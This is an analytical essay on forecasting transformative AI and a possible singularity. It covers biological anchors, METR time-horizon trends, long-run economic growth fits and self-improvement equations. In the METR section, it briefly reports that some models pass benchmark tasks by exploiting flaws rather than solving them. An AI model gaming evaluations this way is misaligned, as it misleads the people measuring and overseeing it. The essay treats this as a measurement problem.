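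Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using biology to set the range. The low estimate is based on a human lifetime. A brain doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years. The high estimate is based on evolution, and counts about 10⁴¹ operations in all the nervous systems that lived during the evolution that led to humans. The estimates in between are based on the size of the human genome and on how much training a neural network as powerful as the brain would need.

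The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or about 56 doublings. At one doubling a year, the choice of anchor alone can move the date by about 56 years. To deal with this range, Cotra weighted each anchor using her own judgment, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, training budgets would grow and better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. The result was a smooth curve of probability by year, reaching 50% by about 2050.

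In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, though the biological figures hadn't changed. She now had a lower bar for transformative AI in mind and found it more plausible that kinds of training that use less computing power would be enough.

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the amount of computing required for AGI falls as people understand the problem better.

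Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month that the method does not need AI to work like a brain. It assumes that today's approach, training a large network by trial and error, would succeed with enough computing, and it uses biology to guess how much is enough. If someone finds a better approach first, transformative AI comes sooner. He therefore read the dates as a soft upper limit and as support for the claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century.

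This reply seems to me to concede much of Yudkowsky's objection. The objection is a strong reason to doubt 2050 as a best guess, but a much weaker reason to doubt it as a latest date, which better ideas would bring forward. That limit is soft because it fails if training a brain-sized network needs something besides more computing, such as data that nobody has.

### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

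Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, an anchor she had given little weight.

Most of this growth comes from buying more chips. Epoch estimated in early 2026 that the combined capacity of the world's AI chips was doubling every seven months, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles only about every two years or a little more. Spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so growth in total capacity has to slow toward the growth in computing power per dollar, unless chips start to improve much faster.

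The date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. Grok 4's training compute is about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Growth of 4.5 times a year would close the gap in 22 years, while doubling every two years would take 95. More efficient software would shorten both periods by reducing the number of operations needed.

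## Extrapolating the tasks that AI systems can do

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much computing is enough. Forecasters can instead measure what AI systems already do and extrapolate from that. The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A forecaster still has to choose a threshold, such as tasks that take a person a month.

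### From human working time to a trend line

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. A model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which here describes how success falls as tasks get longer, not growth over time. If t is a task's length in human time, the curve amounts to

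probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls with task length near that horizon. METR estimates both for each model. It then plots h on a logarithmic axis against release date and fits a straight line to the record-setting models, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. The model's success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

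| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

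The first five rows show the figures that METR (2026) published in January with a new set of 228 tasks. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). In May 2026, METR added a stronger model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

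### The choice of window

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). The last column counts from May 2026.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a month-long horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months | early 2028 |
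| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 15 months | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months | early 2027 |

The statistical intervals don't cover this disagreement. METR's interval for the trend since 2019 was 162 to 223 days on its original tasks, which doesn't overlap with its interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 on the current tasks. Choosing between the trends requires judging whether growth changed pace, which is a structural uncertainty.

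The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days that overlapped heavily with the long-run interval. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The evidence that growth sped up after 2023 is therefore much stronger on the new tasks than on the original ones.

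A longer window includes more models but is slow to reflect a change in the growth rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that a METR staff member made when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, the forecaster raised this to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That increase was more than half of the doublings forecast for the whole year.

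### Success rates, human times and cheating

The 50% success rate is a convention. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), so it depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, then b is 1 and its 99% horizon on the same curve is about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

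The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. Requiring 80% success puts the month-long horizon two doublings further away, which adds 6 to 13 months. METR finds that the horizon grows at a similar rate at 50% and 80% success on its tasks, so the stricter standard delays the date without slowing the growth.

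The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's average includes only people who finished.

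The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the whole line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 moves the date by about three and a half months at the fastest of METR's three rates and almost eight at the slowest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope by making those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones.

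Some models also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in it rather than solving it. METR searches for such runs and has people review them. The horizon is lower if METR counts these runs as failures than if it counts them as successes. In June 2026, its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted them. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate.

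### Readings above 16 hours

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The strongest models now pass most of the long tasks, so there are few failures from which to determine where success drops to 50%. The estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on a handful of tasks. METR (2026) called the task set nearly saturated in a February progress report, and since May it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

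The measurements quickly lose precision. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. One of the graph's main authors had already complained, in a January note from METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Marcus is right that the problem is smaller at 80% success, where Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 4 hours is still within the range of METR's tasks.

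*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Adding longer tasks means that models again fail some of them, which the method requires, but longer tasks are also the most expensive to time with real people.

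### Fitting other curves to the same series

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the others. METR rejects a logistic trend because growth hasn't slowed and because small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. The second reason is stronger, since steady growth so far doesn't rule out a ceiling.

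That comparison ended before the period of fastest growth. The shorter doubling times in later windows could come from a hyperbola or a double exponential, but also from a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, models complete months-long tasks by late 2026.

The data barely constrain the date of a singularity. Only one hyperbola of the form C/(t₀ − t)^k passes through the table's figures for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and it becomes infinite in May 2027. Moving Opus 4.6 to the bottom of its interval delays that date to 2034, while moving it to the top brings it forward to June 2026, which has already passed. A fit to all the models would be more stable, but it would still depend heavily on the latest measurements, which are the least certain.

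The scale may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

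Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, in 2023, and OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. Lee puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes. The crossing would exaggerate growth in any window that includes it, but it can't explain everything. From o1 to Opus 4.6, entirely above the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is nearly 150 days, still shorter than in the long-run trend.

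### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks instead of using human working times. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

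*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a later Epoch estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. These figures look more like a single change of pace than a hyperbola, in which the yearly gain would keep growing.

Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 8 points a year then means a doubling every seven or eight months, and a gain of 14 points means one every four months. These rates agree well with METR's slower and faster trends, but this is weak confirmation because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. Whether progress is "exponential" also depends on the unit, since the same steady progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and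 an exponential curve when the time horizon is measured in hours.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of people too small and biased, for anyone to infer much from the graph about the automation of real work. METR itself lists many differences between its tasks and real work. Its tasks seldom involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Its contractors also lack the background knowledge of people who do the job every day and would often finish sooner.

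Estimates based on benchmarks can now be roughly compared with figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and b equal to 1 would succeed at over 80% of three-hour tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and says that benchmark-based estimates are more than 30 times longer.

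He also argues that real work is improving far more slowly than the graphs imply. Whether it is depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both results are crude, since they come from two points each and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of lengths measured. Staff may also have changed the kinds of tasks they give agents as the models improved. Still, agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and METR's benchmark doesn't show this difference.

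### What could make a score speed up

Even a real acceleration in a score doesn't show that AI is improving AI. More spending on chips makes the trend steeper for as long as spending keeps accelerating, and a new training method can lift scores for a year or two. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Marcus gives much of the credit to tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters. Feedback from AI would keep making the trend steeper as the models improved, but over a year or two its effect could look the same as that of these other causes.

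METR therefore had to look beyond the graph when it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviews. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, the record could be a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the same pace before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that reading.

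METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out extra computing power as the source, and judged that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found instead that much of the speed-up appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that would settle the disagreement.

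## Fitting the history of population and the economy

Measurements of AI capability cover less than a decade, which is too short to show whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. The related feedback between people and ideas has a record thousands of years long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Researchers agree that growth sped up in between but disagree about how. If it accelerated smoothly, a forecaster can extend the curve to a singularity, but if it jumped a few times between steady phases, the forecaster has to guess the next jump from the earlier ones.

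### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the smooth reading its standard form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a larger population grows faster, and Kremer derived this from two older claims. The first is Thomas Malthus's claim that population grows until it has used up any surplus over bare subsistence. The second is that everyone can use the same idea at once, so one person's discovery can raise everyone's output.

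Sandberg sets out a simple version. Output Y depends on technology A and population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. It reflects the fixed supply of land, which means that twice as many people produce less than twice as much. Population adjusts until output per person, Y/L, equals the subsistence level. Holding Y/L constant gives

L ∝ A^((1 − α)/α)

If α is a third, the exponent is 2, so technology that is 1% better supports about 2% more people. Kremer also assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, so (dA/dt)/A = BL. Population grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology:

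(dL/dt)/L = [B(1 − α)/α] × L

The per-capita growth rate of the population, L, is therefore proportional to L. Multiplying by L gives dL/dt ∝ L², whose solution is almost exactly the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted.

The result depends on how old ideas help people find new ones. In Kremer's equation, each person's contribution to technology is proportional to existing technology. If each person instead added a fixed amount, the growth rate would rise only with the square root of population when α is a third, and growth would be exponential when α is a half.

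Kremer tested the theory by comparing growth rates with population over a million years, and found them roughly proportional for most of that time. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his account of this second test. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the most populous region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

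The second test is attractive because it doesn't rely on growth rates from prehistory. But it has only a few data points, and something other than population could have produced the same order, since the larger landmasses also had more plants and animals to domesticate.

### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the main alternative in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which treated history as a few phases of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He fitted these phases to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back two million years.

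Adding several exponentials together gives a curve in which the fastest-growing one eventually takes over. Hanson also allowed the takeover to be sudden or gradual, by combining an old phase x and a new phase y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever phase is bigger, and a value near zero spreads the change over a long time. In the fit, the move to farming was sharp (a = 2.4) and the move to industry was very gradual (a = 0.094).

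| Phase | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7% by his measure, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a simple hyperbola. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted almost as well, with an error of 1.8%.

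Industrial output would double every 6.3 years once farming no longer held it back. World output has never grown that fast. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, and he attributed the gap to the slow transition from farming to industry. His fitted values imply that world output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by the earlier speed-up factors of 246 and 144 gives new doubling times of 9 and 16 days. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Even if the economy doubled only every 16 days, it would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year.

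The precision comes from having two speed-ups that happen to be similar. If the logarithms of speed-ups follow a normal distribution, two observations give a standard 95% range for the next doubling time of about 50 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, growth would be slower than in the industrial phase. Hanson added a third case, the growth of animal brains before humans, which gives an estimate of 15 days, but brain size isn't economic output.

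The estimate also depends on the model. The last row of the table below replaces the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years with the 19 years that the latest doubling actually took.

| Basis | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hanson's first announcement, June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| Sum of four exponentials | 18 days to 4 years |
| Three phases with adjustable transitions | 9 to 16 days |
| Three phases, starting from a 19-year doubling | 4 weeks to 5 months |

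The first row comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson (1998) sent to a mailing list. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

Hanson's dates for the next phase are even less precise. If the industrial phase multiplied world product only as much as hunting or farming had, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of each phase's own term while that phase dominates moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also refitted his models to data that stopped in 1900. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-phase model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry in 2060. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the growth rates.

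### Random shocks and the year 2047

A smooth curve can't represent plagues, wars or lucky inventions, and these affect everything that follows. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which David Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy, builds such shocks into the accelerating model. Roodman used gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without the shocks, his equation amounts to

dY/dt = sY^p

where s and p are constants to fit. Growth is exponential if p is 1, and any p above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. Kremer's theory has p = 2 for population. Roodman estimated p at about 1.55 for output. He then added a random disturbance at every moment, using the branch of mathematics that economists use to price stock options. Growth always continues from wherever the last shock left the economy, so one early setback can delay the whole path.

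When he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, one simulated history exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year was 1527. The actual record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median moved to 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years.

That range, from 2031 to 2063, covers only the uncertainty in the median explosion date that comes from estimating the model's constants. Even if we knew the median exactly, random shocks would still scatter the possible dates around it. Neither source of spread covers structural uncertainty, the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this figure can only describe the equation, because nobody could be that sure of anything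 about the world economy.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking where the next figure fell among its predictions. If the model were right, the 14 results should have been spread evenly across the percentiles of the predicted range. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all fell above the 90th percentile. Three in a row that high would occur by chance in only about 1% of series of 14. Four results since 1990 were all low, because the world economy had grown more slowly and steadily than the model predicted.

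On a smooth curve with p = 1.55 and a singularity in 2047, output should have grown to about two and a half times its 2000 level by 2019. It should also have been growing by about 6.5% a year by then, but growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's phases and Roodman's hyperbola, which differ on almost everything before 1900, thus overestimated growth in the same two decades by a similar amount.

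Roodman also built models with several inputs, including labor, capital and technology. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. Growth accelerated for a long time in each version, so past acceleration can't be used to predict whether a collapse will follow.

In 2001, the physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted population, output and stock-market data with powers of the time left before a singularity, and let the exponent be a complex number. This makes the curve oscillate as it accelerates, with each cycle shorter than the last by a constant factor. They estimated that the singularity would come in 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt change of regime. The oscillations need at least three more adjustable numbers, for their size, spacing and starting point. A curve that flexible can follow irregular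 data closely even when the irregularities have nothing to do with a coming singularity.

### How people estimated the ancient economy

Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated income per person from how fast the population was growing. For most of history, then, the output series is derived from the population series, so a good fit to one does little to confirm a fit to the other. Both methods also assume that people lived near subsistence, which is half of Kremer's theory.

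Hanson's hunting phase is based on even less evidence. He replaced De Long's oldest figures with two estimates from genetic studies, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Growing from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. These two end points alone therefore give almost the same doubling time as the fit, which is 224,000 years, and one of the two speed-ups behind the forecast depends on them.

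In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined these sources and several archaeological data sets. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found very little support for smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a single jump in growth around that time fitted the data at least as well. The best-grounded archaeological series seemed weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. He also thought Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to pre-industrial growth.

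In the forum discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that the case for acceleration before 1500 depends largely on the estimated population around the time of Christ. He supposed that population had grown fivefold between then and 1700. At the same rate, it would have increased 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates put that increase at roughly 40- to 75-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the ancient figure is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is close enough to the estimates that the acceleration nearly disappears.

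Christiano accepted that errors of this size are plausible, but thought they should leave us more uncertain without making jumps more likely. A model with three exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that the three-exponential model fits the data after 1500 badly, and Garfinkel trusts those data most.

Garfinkel answered that a real transition need not look like the sum of two neat exponentials. The period also begins with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize in Europe, Asia and Africa after Columbus, which many historians think caused much of the population surge that followed. Even recent figures are uncertain. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

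To see how much the result depends on the Industrial Revolution, Garfinkel fitted Kremer's population figures only up to 1700. In the notation used for Roodman's model, he estimated p to be between about 0.8 and 1.5. This range includes exponential growth (p = 1) but excludes the value of 2 that Kremer's theory predicts. Roodman objected that p = 2 was too strict a test, since any value above 1 leads to a singularity. Much of Garfinkel's range lies above 1, so his fit can't rule out a singularity either. Garfinkel himself put little weight on the fit because the population figures are so poor.

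The two also disagreed about what counts as a good fit. A modeler can make any curve fit any data by calling the gaps random error. Roodman's standard, which Kremer's paper also tries to meet, requires the errors to be independent of one another. When several neighboring points all lie on the same side of the curve, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Roodman acknowledged that his own model fails this test in the nineteenth century and again since 1990, and he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

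The data points are not independent either. Historians who estimate population for a series of dates usually fill the gaps using their own idea of how populations grow, so 54 figures produced this way contain much less information than 54 censuses. Despite these problems, the data still support the claim that growth is far faster now than in prehistory. But they don't reliably show the shape of the growth curve in between, which determines the singularity date.

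Roodman pointed out that the episodic reading does not support doubts about an explosion, because if each phase is a hundred times faster than the last, further phases could follow one another within days. Karnofsky makes a similar argument in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth phases to follow a regular pattern. Two past jumps make a third more credible than a century of steady growth would suggest, but they give almost no information about when it would come.

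### Looking for a singularity in modern statistics

Modern national accounts are far more reliable than estimates of ancient populations, and should show early signs of an economic singularity if one is approaching. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

His central question is how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, chiefly labor. If they substitute well, businesses use more computing and less of everything else as computing gets cheaper, so it makes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth toward its own much faster pace. If they substitute poorly, cheap computing soon becomes a small part of total cost, and the economy grows at the pace of whatever improves slowly. A restaurant meal, for example, takes about as much labor as before, however cheap the cash register becomes.

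In the first case, capital should receive a rising share of income, computers and software should form a rising share of capital, and growth in productivity and wages should accelerate. Most of Nordhaus's tests on US data came out negative, and productivity growth in particular had not accelerated. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that extending their trends put a singularity most of a century away, or more.

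Nordhaus's results are better evidence than any fit to prehistory, and they agree with the low results at the end of Roodman's test. They count strongly against an explosion already under way when he collected his data, but less against one that starts later. His data predate AI systems that could do much skilled work, and his tests can detect substitution only once it is large enough to affect national totals.

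### From output back to researchers

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step stopped holding when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Higher output then raised incomes without increasing the number of people who could have ideas.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* why this could have stopped the acceleration. In the growth models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing population of researchers produces only steady growth. These models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, and they predict that growth would accelerate again if more output led to more researchers.

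AI could restore the link. If computers can do research, a company can turn its income into more researchers by buying chips, without waiting two decades for children to grow up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly notes that fertility's limit on population growth might not apply once machines can substitute for human labor.

Roodman gives an example in which every input grows with output. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation, investment adds four units to each input. This triples each input from 2 to 6, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled in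 the first generation, and growth would not have accelerated.

Karnofsky notes that this argument follows from mainstream growth models, so it would still stand if better data on ancient populations showed that growth had never followed a hyperbola. It would be somewhat less believable without a historical example of the same feedback. It also requires that the models be right about the returns to research, and that tasks only people can do don't hold up automated research.

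The argument also makes Roodman's date hard to interpret as a forecast of AI. His equation has no variable for what machines can do. It assumes that output has always fed back into faster growth, even in the decades since 1960, when population growth was slowing. If AI restores the feedback, the timing depends on when AI systems can replace researchers and how much the extra research achieves. Figures for world product since 10,000 BCE contain no information about either, so an explosion in 2047 would match the model's median largely by coincidence.

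## Writing self-improvement as an equation

A model of an intelligence explosion needs a variable that Roodman's equation lacks, the ability of the AI systems themselves. Call it A. The simplest equation in which A feeds its own growth has the same form as his:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is how fast A is rising, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly progress speeds up as A rises. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If p is 0, A rises in a straight line. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date. For example, if p is 2, each doubling takes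 half as long as the last.

If A starts at 1 and p is above 1, A initially grows at rate k and becomes infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With k at 35% a year, that is 2.9 years if p is 2, 5.7 if p is 1.5, 29 if p is 1.1 and 286 if p is 1.01. Moravec (2003) noted in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity comes later as p falls toward 1 but disappears only when p reaches 1. So there is a singularity if p is 1.01 but not if p is 0.99, although after ten years A is 35 in the first case and 31 in the second.

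Real progress need not follow the equation exactly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, point out that if progress is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, the formula gives the latest date at which A can become infinite. If progress is never more than proportional to A, A remains finite at every date.

### A test for any growth law

Nothing requires progress to depend on a power of A. Ord replaces the right side of the equation with any function f(A) and works out how long the climb takes. At level A, capability rises at the rate f(A), so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

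t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, there is a finite-time singularity at t*. If it grows without limit, A never becomes infinite. The function also has to stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth stops.

For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A, it grows like log A, which has no limit. The function A log A lies between these two. For it, the integral grows like log(log A), which is very slow but also has no limit, so there is no singularity. In this case log A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential.

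The table compares several growth laws that start at A = 1 and initially grow at 35% a year. Logarithms are natural, and Moravec's 1 + log A replaces log A because log 1 is zero.

| f(A)/0.35 | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | never |
| A | 2.0 | 5.8 | never |
| A^1.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | after 28.6 years |
| A^1.5 | 2.4 | 64 | after 5.7 years |
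| A(1 + log A) | 2.8 | 116 | never |
| A² | 3.3 | no value | after 2.9 years |
| A(1 + log A)² | 10 | no value | after 2.9 years |

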